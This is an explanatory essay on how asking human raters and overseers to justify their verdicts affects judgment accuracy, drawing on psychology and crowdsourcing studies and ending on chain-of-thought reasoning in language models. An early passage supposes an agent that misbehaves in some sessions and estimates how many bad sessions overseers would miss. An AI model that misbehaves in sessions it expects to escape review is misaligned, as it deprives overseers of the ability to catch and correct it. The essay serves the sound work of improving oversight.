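Expertise should matter too. A rater who reads a lot of fiction but has never edited any is roughly like the untrained wine drinker. If asked why one story is better, they may write "more vivid" and then choose the story that fits the phrase. An experienced editor could name the actual difference, so explaining would probably impair their judgment less.

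One large difference is that an overseer can usually look at the output while judging it, whereas witnesses had to rely on memory. If descriptions do harm by replacing a memory, keeping the output on the screen should prevent most of that harm. But a rater who has just listed a story's features could still reread the story feature by feature. On a typical form, raters also comment right after reading and give a verdict right after commenting, while the 2014 replications always put a 20-minute gap either before or after the description.

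Memory matters more when a person reviews a long agent session and judges it only at the end, or must decide whether today's behavior resembles something they saw last week. In these cases, a written description made some time after the events would come closest to the conditions that impaired recognition most.

Extra caution could affect overseers' verdicts even when they can still see all the evidence. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 sessions, and overseers flag sessions at the rates in the last row of the table. They would catch about 14 of the 20 and wrongly flag 245 harmless sessions if they didn't write a description first, compared with about 9 and 167 if they did. The shorter list would save work, but overseers would miss five more bad sessions. If caution were the only cause, a developer could offset it by telling overseers to flag on weaker suspicion. But if overseers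 had also become worse at telling bad sessions from harmless ones, this wouldn't restore that ability.

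## Listing reasons changes which considerations count

Listing reasons can change how much weight an overseer gives each quality of an answer, even when the answer is still in view. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of someone who likes a Monet painting and then tries to say why. The easiest things to put into words may be that some of the colors are unpleasant and that the subject, a haystack, is boring. Neither had much to do with the person's first reaction, but both sound like reasons, so the person may decide that the painting isn't so good after all.

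We can think of a verdict as a weighted sum of the qualities being judged. On this account, reasons analysis (listing reasons before giving a verdict) shifts weight toward qualities that are easy to state and away from the rest. Unlike verbal overshadowing, this shift requires no damage to memory.

Listing reasons changes the verdict only if the qualities that are easy to state support a different verdict from the others. Someone who likes a painting and says it is because of the colors will still like it, even if the colors played no part. A reason can therefore have low faithfulness without harming the verdict. Wilson and colleagues also expect listing reasons to do little harm when people judge something like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one, and those are probably the real ones.

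### Jams, courses and posters

In the best-known test, Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to JoVE, which publishes filmed experiments, the five jams had come 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th in a ranking by seven trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. Then everyone rated the jams.

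The correlation between the students' ranking of the five jams and the experts' was 0.55 among students who hadn't analyzed their reasons and 0.11 among those who had. A student who swapped the experts' first and third choices, and also their fourth and fifth, would score 0.5, and ranking the jams at random would score 0 on average.

In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses, and their choices were compared with how students had evaluated those courses. Some participants analyzed their reasons, while others had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with the course evaluations than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analyzing reasons drew attention to the wrong criteria, whereas evaluating every attribute made people's judgments more moderate, so that the courses seemed more alike. Many rating forms,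 including the one the Nvidia raters used, involve a similar evaluation of each attribute. Using a long list of qualities to score instead of a justification box may therefore only replace one distortion with another.

Expert rankings are a questionable standard for jam, since a student who enjoys the jam ranked 44th isn't making a mistake. Wilson and colleagues accepted this and, in the 1993 study, asked whether people stayed happy with their own choices. They showed 43 women two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All the women then rated the posters and, unexpectedly, got to choose one to take home.

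Women who had given reasons rated the art posters lower than the comparison group did (about 6 versus 7 on a nine-point scale) and the humorous ones higher (about 5.5 versus 4). Eight of the 22 women who had given reasons took a humorous poster, compared with one of the 21 in the comparison group. Their written reasons may explain the difference, since they gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, while their comments on the art posters were more evenly split.

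An experimenter phoned the women an average of about 25 days later. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for. Women who had analyzed their reasons scored about half a standard deviation lower on these questions. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons faded and the women went back to judging posters as they usually did. If they are right, a rating form that asks for reasons collects the verdict when those reasons have the most influence.

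Women who gave reasons but still chose an art poster should have had nothing to regret, yet they too were less satisfied than women who chose one without giving reasons. The groups are too small to tell whether this difference is due to chance or whether analyzing a poster makes people like it slightly less.

The effects were stronger among women who had taken fewer art courses, although this difference wasn't statistically significant for satisfaction. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn had earlier found the same pattern in political attitudes. People who know a subject well tend to have consistent beliefs about it, so whichever ones come to mind will support the view they already hold.

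### Consistency, delay and the choice of standard

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks doubt some of the conclusions people draw from the jam study. In the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, they note that students' ratings closely matched how much they said they liked the jams when giving reasons. Students who thought the experimenters might check for consistency could have deliberately made the two match. Their ratings would then have changed even though their actual preferences had not.

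The procedure made it look unlikely that anyone would check the ratings against the reasons. In the version that Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel demonstrate on video, the experimenter throws the written reasons away and participants rate the jams in private. In the poster study, the experimenter also dropped the reasons in a trash can, and the women put their ratings through a slot in a covered box and picked a poster while alone in the room. Their ratings still closely matched their reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93. People may want to be consistent even when nobody is looking, but then that pressure is one way that giving reasons affects a verdict. It is probably stronger on a real rating form, where the same person may read both the justification and the verdict.

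Newell and Shanks also point out that most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them. The tastes may have blurred together by then, leaving students to rely on whatever was easy to remember. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote about each jam straight after tasting it, and they agreed with the experts more closely. Five students provide only weak evidence, but the result would be worth following up because a rater who reads two long answers before commenting on either is in a similar position to the students who tasted all the jams first.

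The jam study doesn't seem to have had a direct replication comparable to the 31-laboratory test of the robbery video. The nearest thing is an experiment by Nalini Ambady, which Newell and Shanks describe. In her earlier work, people who watched ten-second clips of college teachers gave ratings that agreed well with end-of-semester evaluations by the teachers' own students. Ambady then divided a new set of people into four groups:

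- The first rated each teacher's effectiveness without any extra task.
- The second counted backward from 1,000 in nines while watching.
- The third spent a minute after each clip listing reasons for their rating.
- The fourth sat for a minute after each clip before rating.

People who listed reasons were much less accurate than the other three groups, which did about equally well. Waiting a minute did no harm by itself, so delay alone can't explain the result.

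Newell and Shanks accept that analyzing reasons can change a choice, but they object that few studies show the choice getting objectively worse rather than just less like other people's. This objection matters when an overseer is checking facts or code. But when a developer wants to know which answer users will like, other people's opinions are the right standard, and moving away from them is an error. Newell and Shanks also object that these studies don't prove the original preference had unconscious causes. That matters little for oversight, because the weight people give each consideration can shift whether or not they were aware of it.

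### Judging how well two stories match

Overseers often judge whether two things are alike in the way that matters, such as when they compare an AI's proof with a reference solution. In *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) tested how giving reasons affects this kind of judgment. In one of their stories, a hunter shoots featherless arrows at a hawk and misses. The hawk realizes that the hunter wants feathers and gives him some, and the hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

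People compared stories like this one with others. In one, a country fires badly aimed missiles at its neighbor, the neighbor offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace. This has the same plot as the hawk story but different characters and objects. Another has similar characters and objects but a different plot. In it, an eagle gives a sportsman some of her feathers in return for a promise not to attack eagles, and he later shoots her with a bolt that carries those feathers.

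After reading each pair, some people wrote down their reasons for the rating they were about to give. Others did a crossword, wrote out the first story from memory, or went straight to rating how well the stories matched, from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings from the second experiment, which had 128 participants:

| What people did before rating | Same plot, different characters and objects | Similar characters and objects, different plot | Gap |
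|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Crossword | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Recalled the first story | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Gave reasons | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

Giving reasons barely changed how people rated a true analogy, but it made them rate a superficial likeness much higher, which narrowed the gap between the two. Recalling the story didn't narrow the gap, so writing about the material wasn't enough to cause the effect.

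The reasons people wrote help explain this. Each person listed about 27 similarities and only three or four differences, so asking for reasons had mostly led them to look for ways the stories matched. They seldom mentioned the plot, and about four-fifths of those mentions were vague, such as saying that the two stories had the same theme. A third of their claims that two stories shared a plot were wrong.

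The evidence for the shift in weights is modest. Sieck and colleagues call the loss of discrimination small. In their first experiment, with 72 people, it was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The general rise in ratings was larger and appeared in both experiments. Participants also couldn't look back at the stories, whereas most overseers could look back at what they are judging.

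Even so, people overseeing AI could plausibly make this mistake. A reviewer who has to say why an AI's proof matches the reference solution may write that both use induction and define the same function, without noticing that the AI's proof assumes what it is supposed to prove. Sieck and colleagues suggest that training people to state reasons more precisely might help, but they didn't test this.

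### Tasks on which reasons help

Giving reasons can improve or worsen judgment, depending on the task. In one laboratory study, *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that explicit reasoning lowered the quality of people's judgments on an intuitive task and raised it on an analytic one. They measured quality objectively on the intuitive task, which partly answers the objection that the harm is only a matter of taste.

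Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, suggests why the task matters. Analysis gives an exact answer if people know the right rule and apply it correctly, but errors become more likely as the rule gets more complicated. Intuition is rarely exact but usually close, unless something biases it. In his example, a shopper expects to pay about $100 because the cart looks as full as usual, but the clerk misplaces a decimal point and asks for $2,376.53. A justified verdict can go wrong in the same way if one step is badly mistaken, even when every step is written out.

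The effect of deliberation also depends on expertise. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, describe a study by Mamede and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed complex cases. Experts were 50% more accurate when they worked through a structured procedure than when they gave an immediate diagnosis. Novices did worse after deliberating than when they answered at once. The procedure seems to have helped only doctors who already knew the relevant facts.

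### The dispute over unconscious thought

People often cite the jam study as support for trusting the unconscious mind, but the most famous claim of that kind has held up poorly. In 2006 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues showed people 12 facts about each of four fictional cars, one fact at a time. Some people then spent four minutes thinking about which car to choose, while others solved anagrams. About 60% of the anagram group picked the best car, compared with 25% of the group that thought about the choice, which is no better than guessing. Dijksterhuis argued that people kept thinking about the cars unconsciously while solving anagrams, and that unconscious thought could handle more information than conscious thought.

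Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, counted 55 published experiments that compared deliberation with distraction before a choice. Distraction led to better choices in 25 and deliberation in four, while 26 showed no significant difference. The researchers then ran an experiment that met every condition under which earlier studies had found the strongest effects, but they found no advantage for distraction. Another Dutch experiment also found no advantage among almost 400 participants, about 60% of whom chose the best option whatever they had done beforehand.

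These failures count against the idea that distraction improves choices, but they don't show what listing reasons does. People in the deliberation groups thought quietly and didn't have to write a justification. The task also couldn't test whether listing reasons makes people neglect what they can't put into words, because it involved little tacit knowledge. The facts came as short phrases such as "is fuel efficient", and the best car was the one with the most good features.

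Newell and Shanks point out that when distracted people outperform people who deliberated, it may be because distraction helps or because deliberation hurts. Only a third group that chooses immediately can separate these explanations. Ambady's experiment had such a group. Compared with that group, distraction made no difference, but listing reasons made judgments worse.

The failed replications weaken the broad claim that thinking is bad for complex choices, since people who deliberated usually did about as well as people who didn't. Where deliberation did harm, the procedure may have been the cause. Payne and colleagues found that people who had to think for a fixed time chose worse than people who could stop when they liked, who did as well as people who were distracted. A form that requires a paragraph on every pair may similarly keep raters searching for considerations after they have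 found the ones that matter.

### Weighing distortion against noise

Besides changing how much weight a judge gives each consideration, giving reasons might make the judge less erratic, for instance by prompting the judge to reread the answer. Whether the verdict improves depends on both effects, and an invented example shows how they trade off.

Suppose raters are judging short stories. A story's quality is Q = 0.6A + 0.8T, where A is something raters can easily state, such as how coherent the plot is, and T is something they notice but can't explain, such as whether the narrator's voice is convincing. A and T are independent and each has variance 1, so Q also has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

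A judge who gives no reasons weighs both correctly but reports Q plus random noise with a variance of 1. The judge's validity, measured as the correlation between the verdict and true quality, is 1/√(1 + 1), or about 0.71.

When the judge has to give reasons, the verdict becomes 0.9A + 0.3T plus noise. Its covariance with quality is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78, and its variance before adding noise is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. If giving reasons lowers the noise variance from 1 to 0.2, validity is 0.78/√1.1, or about 0.74, which is better than without reasons. If the noise variance falls only to 0.5, validity is 0.78/√1.4, or about 0.66, which is worse. Giving reasons helps only if the noise variance falls below about 0.32, where the reduction in noise starts to outweigh the error from the distorted weights.

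These differences in validity change how often a judge picks the better of two stories by only a few percentage points. If everything follows a normal distribution, a judge with a validity of 0.66 picks the better story about 73% of the time, compared with 75% at 0.71 and about 77% at 0.74.

Noise may not fall at all. In *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments* (Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone, 1996), people rated how much they liked 64 cartoon faces in one experiment and 60 yearbook photographs in another. The half who thought about their reasons before each rating weighted the features of the faces less consistently. If the noise variance in the example stays at 1 while the weights shift, validity drops to 0.57.

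The example also assumes that the tacit part of the judgment is useful. Hogarth argues that intuition is only as good as the feedback that shaped it, and a rater who never learns which verdicts were wrong may have picked up bad habits. Suppose T is only polish and quality depends on A alone. The judge who gives no reasons then has a validity of 0.42, and the shift in weights from giving reasons raises it to 0.65 even if the noise stays the same. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point about racial prejudice, which people would do well to change by examining their reasons.

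If T does matter, though, a developer who averages several verdicts has less to gain from asking for reasons. Averaging reduces each rater's random noise, but it can't correct a distortion that all the raters share. Here is the validity of the average verdict, assuming that the raters' noise is independent:

| Judges | Noise variance per rater | One rater | Two raters | Five raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
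| No reasons | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Reasons, large fall in noise | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Reasons, smaller fall in noise | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Asking for reasons works better than not asking only when there is a single rater and giving reasons greatly reduces the noise in their ratings. With as few as two raters, it is better not to ask.

Training a reward model on thousands of verdicts, much like averaging them, largely cancels random errors but leaves a shared distortion in place. Suppose a system could improve either A or T by one unit for the same effort. Judges who give no reasons would reward it more for improving T (0.8, compared with 0.6 for A), which is the better improvement. Judges who give reasons would reward it three times as much for improving A as for improving T, so it would learn to write stories with tidier plots and neglect the narrator's voice.

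## Having to justify a verdict to someone else

In the jam and poster studies, the experimenters took care to convince people that nobody would read their reasons. Overseers can rarely assume that. A developer may read the justifications on a rating form and stop sending work to raters whose reasons look poor. People who expect an audience may think harder, to avoid looking foolish, but they may also favor a verdict that the audience will accept.

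Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on accountability to an audience and asked when it reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that it is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically if they learn about it before forming an opinion, and if the audience meets these conditions:

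- People don't know which conclusion the audience favors.
- The audience wants accurate judgments.
- It cares more about how people reached a judgment than about which one they reached.
- It is reasonably well informed.
- It has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who have to justify a verdict can simply agree with their audience if they know what it thinks, and they tend to look for ways to defend a view they have already committed to.

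Raters usually know before they judge that they will have to give reasons, which is the right time to know. But they often also have a good idea of what the reviewer wants. Suppose a reviewer has twice sent back verdicts that favored a long answer. The next time, the rater can pick the short answer to avoid having the verdict sent back again. The two would then agree more often, which could look like better judgment.

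There is some evidence that professionals do this. In *Do the Right Thing: Diverging Effects of Accountability in a Managerial Context*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasize either the most accurate information or information that was acceptable to the people they answered to.

### Choosing the option that is easiest to defend

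People can also favor an option that is easy to defend when they don't know what the audience wants. Simonson (1989) tested this in *Choice Based on Reasons* with choices between products. One choice was between a six-pack of beer that cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, and another that cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. Which one is better depends on how much a person cares about quality.

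Simonson then added a third beer for some of the students. It had the same quality rating as the $2.80 beer, 75, but cost $3.10. Adding it doesn't help a shopper decide whether ten points of quality are worth 90 cents, but it makes the $2.80 beer easier to defend, because that beer is clearly better than the new one. Other students saw a third beer that was a more expensive version of the $1.90 one. Earlier research had found that adding an inferior option like this draws people to the option it resembles, which is known as the attraction effect.

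The main experiment had 372 business students. Simonson promised some of them that their choices would stay confidential. The others had to put their names on the questionnaire, and learned that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to justify them. These are the percentages who chose the $2.80 beer:

| What students expected | Third beer was a worse version of the $2.80 beer | Third beer was a worse version of the $1.90 beer | Gap |
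|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 67% | 57% | 10 points |
| Possibly having to justify the choice | 87% | 53% | 34 points |

Across the two beers and two cars that Simonson tested, the gap was on average about 17 points larger among students who might have to justify their choices. In a statistical model of all the choices, being clearly better than a third option multiplied the odds of choosing a product by about 3.2 when choices were confidential and by about 5 when students might have to justify them. The difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

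This partly answers the objection that experiments on giving reasons show only that people's tastes change. Even though there is no correct beer, a preference between two beers shouldn't depend on which useless third beer is on the list. The students who might have to justify their choices spent longer on the questionnaire (25.7 minutes compared with 23.0), and they didn't know their classmates' tastes. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, not knowing the audience's view should encourage careful thought, but here it seems to have made students look for an argument that would persuade anyone.

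Simonson also expected people who had to justify their choice to favor the middle option in a set of three, as a safe compromise. Students chose a product more often when it was in the middle, by 17.5 points on average, but expecting to justify the choice added only 2.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The added effect had been significant in a pilot study with 147 students, and it was again among the students at Simonson's own university, who took the warning about justification more seriously.

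Another 100 students predicted how a class would react to each choice. They thought the middle option was less likely to draw criticism, but no easier to justify. Some described people who pick middle options as "wishy washy". So an audience may make people avoid criticism without making them look for better reasons.

An overseer could make the same mistake when ranking three answers. Suppose A is short and clear, B is thorough, and C is a copy of B with an error in it. A rater who has to justify ranking B first can truthfully write that B is more accurate than C, but this has no bearing on whether B is better than A. The problem can't arise in this form when raters see only two answers at a time.

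### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Overseers can be held accountable for outcomes, such as whether a patch they approved later failed, or for process, such as what they checked before approving it. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on management, describes balancing the two as a dilemma that managers face repeatedly. In AI oversight, process accountability is often the only option, because nobody finds out which verdicts were right.

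Process accountability, where people must justify how they reached a judgment, has a better reputation than outcome accountability, where they must answer for the result. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) summarizes earlier research in which people who had to justify their process used more of the available information, although in one study they also used irrelevant information more often. In three experiments by de Langhe and colleagues (2011), people accountable for the process judged more accurately than people accountable for the outcome when the task could be solved by weighing separate pieces of information. When the task was better suited to remembering similar cases, the two groups did equally well.

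DeCaro and colleagues (2011) suggested that accountability could even do harm. They videotaped people who were learning to sort things into categories. Being filmed made no difference when a simple rule defined the categories, but it slowed learning when people had to integrate several features at once. The people being filmed seem to have abandoned their implicit sense of the categories and tried explicit rules instead.

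Hoffmann and colleagues combine these findings into a prediction. A teacher can grade an essay by weighing qualities such as its reasoning and style, or by recalling similar essays and their grades. If having to justify a grade pushes the teacher toward weighing, it should help when weighing works well and hurt when memory works better. This is close to the worry about tacit judgment in oversight, since an experienced reviewer may recognize a bad patch by its resemblance to earlier ones.

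### Judging how poisonous a bug is

To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues had people estimate the toxicity of drawings of bugs. The bugs differed in the length of their legs, antennae and wings and in their number of spots, and each feature had a value from 0 to 5. In one experiment, toxicity was a weighted sum of the four features:

y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

In the other, the effect of a feature also depended on the others:

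y = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5

A bug with the values 5, 5, 4 and 0 has a toxicity of 43 under the first formula and about 29 under the second. People can learn the first formula by working out how much each feature matters. The second is very hard to work out, and people do better by remembering bugs they have already seen.

Participants judged 25 bugs ten times each and learned the correct answer after every judgment. In 20 of these 250 trials, chosen at random, people in the justification group had to explain their estimate well enough for someone else to reproduce it, without giving the number. The request came after the estimate, so it could affect that estimate only because people knew it might come. To encourage good explanations, the study gave people a better chance of winning a €50 voucher the closer another person came to their estimate using the explanation.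 Everyone then judged 15 new bugs without feedback or justifications.

The memory task had 144 participants, including a third group who didn't write a justification but divided each selected estimate into the amounts contributed by the four features. This group was there to separate the effect of answering to someone from the effect of putting a judgment into words. The weighing task had 110 participants and no such group. These are the results on the new bugs, where a lower error is better:

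| Task | Group | Average error | People whose estimates best fitted weighing | People whose estimates best fitted memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory works better | Justified estimates | 6.2 | 24 of 49 | 24 of 49 |
| Memory works better | Divided up estimates | 5.7 | 17 of 47 | 30 of 47 |
| Memory works better | Neither | 5.5 | 21 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Weighing works better | Justified estimates | 6.2 | 43 of 55 | 10 of 55 |
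| Weighing works better | Neither | 5.8 | 48 of 55 | 6 of 55 |

Both predictions failed. On the memory task, the errors were between five and six times as likely if the groups didn't differ as if they did. On the weighing task, the errors were about 11 times as likely if justification had no effect as if it helped. Having to justify estimates didn't change which strategy people used on either task, or how consistently they judged the same bug, but it slightly lowered their confidence in the trials where they had to write something.

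People who gave better justifications weren't better judges. The correlation between justification quality and success at the end of training was about −0.03 on the memory task and 0.16 on the weighing task. Most explanations mentioned only superficial features of the bugs.

These results cast doubt on the case for process accountability, because most earlier experiments compared it with outcome accountability rather than with no accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may worsen people's judgment, so that process accountability only looks good by comparison.

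They also give reasons why their own experiments might have missed an effect. Participants had to justify only 8% of their estimates, and to a stranger they would never meet. They earned money for accuracy on every trial, so they had a reason to try hard whether or not anyone read their explanations. More detailed questions might have helped them examine how they reached their estimates, as a structured procedure seems to have done for the experienced doctors in Mamede and colleagues' study.

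A developer who asks for reasons on a random sample of verdicts uses much the same design. The bug experiments suggest that such spot checks would neither help nor harm much if overseers already try hard and quickly learn when they are wrong, which is not true of many overseers.

### Crowd workers who had to quote their evidence

People who label data online for small payments have much less reason to be careful. They earn a fixed amount per item, so they often work quickly, and they may never learn whether a label was right. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues tested whether such workers judge better if they have to support each label with evidence (*Why Is That Relevant?*, 2016). *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) reports the same experiment in more detail.

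McDonnell and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search, such as one for dogs to adopt. The workers chose from four labels, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task they gave only a label, and in the other they also had to give a rationale, which was two or three sentences copied from the page to support the label. Five workers judged each page in each version, giving 3,500 judgments per version. The researchers compared these with existing expert labels, checking only whether the worker and the expert agreed that the page was relevant or not relevant.

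| Task | Accuracy of one worker | Accuracy of a majority vote of five | Agreement between workers (kappa) | Time per page for experienced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 65% | 84% | 0.61 | 27 seconds |
| Label and excerpt | 80% | 92% | 0.79 | 29 seconds |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the improvement came entirely from asking workers to provide them. Three workers who gave excerpts reached almost 90% accuracy, beating five workers who gave only labels, and took less time in total (about 87 seconds instead of 135). Those times are for workers who had completed at least 20 pages. Workers took longer when they started, and they sped up more slowly if they had to find excerpts.

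Giving reasons may add more time in other settings. Kutlu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues (2007) in which trusted annotators highlighted the words in a movie review that showed whether it was positive or negative. This took them about twice as long as labeling alone. They may have been more thorough, and they had to mark several passages per review.

In the invented example about short stories, asking for reasons stopped being worthwhile with as few as two raters. Here, excerpts still helped when five workers voted, although the gain shrank from 15 points to 8. We would expect this if the excerpts mostly prevented careless mistakes and did little to distort judgments. Pointing to a sentence can also usually settle whether a page is about adopting dogs, so we shouldn't expect the same result for whether a narrator's voice is convincing.

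### More thought, more care or different workers

McDonnell and colleagues thought that having to find an excerpt would make people reflect and would discourage cheating, because inventing a plausible excerpt for a random label takes about as much effort as doing the job honestly. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but other research suggests that reflection alone would have less effect.

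Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, gave Mechanical Turk workers 12 statistical reasoning problems, most of which had a tempting wrong answer. They asked 237 people to reflect deeply on each problem and 746 simply to give their best answer. Nobody had to justify their answers. The people told to reflect typically spent about 41 seconds per problem, compared with 33 for the others, and got 61.6% right rather than 58.9%. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. These problems are harder than judging a web page, and the workers had already passed an attention check, so there were probably fewer careless mistakes to prevent. Even so, a gain of less than three points makes it unlikely that extra thought explains most of the 15-point gain from excerpts.

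Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from careless workers skipping or quitting the version of the task that asked for excerpts. Both versions paid five cents per page, and workers could choose whether to do them. Kutlu and colleagues point out that people who expected the excerpts to take longer may have avoided the task, given up or rushed. In the part of the data they could still analyze, both new and experienced workers were more accurate when they gave excerpts, so a difference in experience doesn't explain the result. A difference in carelessness still might, because experienced workers can be careless too.

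If the requirement works by driving away careless people, copying the design will help a developer who recruits from an open marketplace, but not one with a fixed team of raters, where the same people will do the work either way.

It would also explain why crowd workers improved and the people judging bugs did not. Accountability can make careless people more careful or lead them to leave, but the people judging bugs already had a reason to be careful because they were paid for accuracy.

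Putting a choice into words may help even when there is nobody to convince. In *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning* (Leisti and Häkkinen, 2017), students chose the better of two versions of a photograph, which differed in blur, noise, brightness or color. Some typed an explanation for each choice. There was no correct answer, so the researchers counted how often students contradicted themselves by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

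In one experiment, 62 students explained their choices through two blocks of 55 pairs, and the typical number of these contradictions fell from about 14 to 9. In another, 63 students chose silently throughout, and the number fell from about 14 to 11, a decline that wasn't statistically significant. Leisti and Häkkinen conclude that explaining helps people learn what they care about. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the two declines could easily be chance. Explaining did no visible harm here, perhaps because blur and brightness are much easier to describe than what makes a face likable.

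### Quoting evidence or writing an opinion

Most rating forms ask for an opinion in the rater's own words instead of an excerpt, and the results for this kind of justification are less encouraging. Kutlu and colleagues describe three earlier studies of crowd work:

- Chang and colleagues (2017) found that asking workers to justify their labels for images didn't improve accuracy by itself.
- Drapeau and colleagues (2016) had workers justify an answer, read an argument for the opposite answer and then reconsider. This improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels improved it further.
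- Alonso (2009) found that when comments were compulsory, many workers wrote unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically.

An excerpt is easier to check, because a computer can confirm that it appears on the page. A sentence such as "this page is helpful and on topic" fits almost any page, so a worker can write it without reading. The studies used different tasks, so we can't be sure that the form of the justification caused the different results. But if accountability works by making carelessness riskier, we shouldn't expect a justification that nobody can check to reduce it much.

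Excerpts have drawbacks too. Workers can't use them to refer to the guidelines or anything else that isn't on the page. In about 10% of cases, workers entered a set phrase to indicate that no text on the page supported their label.

McDonnell and colleagues also used the excerpts to filter labels. Discarding labels whose excerpts had little in common with those of other workers raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 92% to 96%. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments on 5,000 page-topic pairs, but the same kind of filtering lowered accuracy. An unusual excerpt may come from a careless worker, or from one who noticed something the others missed.

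In a third version of the task, a worker gave a label and an excerpt for other workers to review. Up to four reviewers saw both, said whether they agreed and explained why. Accuracy reached 85% with one reviewer and 96% with four. In one case, the first worker called a page definitely not relevant but quoted a passage about rescue dogs in need of homes, and the reviewer spotted the contradiction. We can't tell how much the excerpts helped overall, because no group of reviewers saw the labels without them.

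### When only one verdict needs a reason

An excerpt can prove that a page is relevant but not that it's irrelevant, because the relevant part might be somewhere else. Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for excerpts only from workers who called a page relevant, but decided against it because workers might then choose "not relevant" to save effort.

Oversight has the same imbalance. A reviewer who rejects a patch can quote the line that fails, but no single line shows that a whole patch is safe. Asking for reasons only when a reviewer rejects something would therefore make approval the easier verdict. If a reviewer is paid five cents for a 30-second judgment, a justification that takes another minute uses ten cents' worth of working time. A reviewer who is unsure about a patch would then have a financial reason to approve it. Asking reviewers who approve a patch to list what they checked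 would make the two verdicts closer in effort and give a second reviewer something to verify.

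## Chain of thought on tasks where deliberation harms people

Reasoning in words can make people worse at recognizing faces or applying rules they can't state, so it might make language models, including those that oversee AI, worse at the same tasks. Liu and colleagues tested this on six tasks, and on three of them reasoning clearly made most of the models worse.

### What writing out the steps does

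A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written. When the model answers a prompt x directly, it generates the answer y from the distribution p(y | x). With a chain of thought, it first generates reasoning r from p(r | x) and then the answer from p(y | x, r), so any mistake in r is part of the input for the answer.

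The extra text also gives the model more computation, because it runs again for every token. This can help even when the text means nothing. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that models could learn to solve two hard algorithmic tasks with a row of dots before the answer, but couldn't solve them without any intermediate text. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a similar effect in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. When the model had to answer competition math problems without writing out any reasoning, it got 45% right, and 51% when filler such as a run of numbers came before the answer.

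Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, use a simple equation to show how mistakes in the written steps could build up:

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γεₖ

Here eₖ is the error in the model's belief after k steps, γ (between 0 and 1) is how far each step moves that belief, and εₖ is random noise. The variable α is how well the step addresses the real problem, from 1 (fully) through 0 (not at all) to −1 (misleading).

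Suppose γ is 0.5, α is 1 and the noise has a variance of 1. Each step then cuts the expected squared error to a quarter of its value and adds 0.25. If a model's first guess has a squared error of 4, the expected error falls to 1.25 after one step and 0.56 after two, and eventually settles near 0.33. A model that starts at 0.1 also ends up near 0.33, so reasoning makes it worse. If the steps are slightly misleading (α = −0.2), the error grows with every step from either starting point.

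Jin and colleagues also let α vary from step to step, and prove that the error then falls up to some number of steps and rises after that. The equation is an assumption about how reasoning works, not a finding. Still, it suggests that we should expect harm when a model's first impression is already better than what it can work out in writing.

### Gains mostly in mathematics and logic

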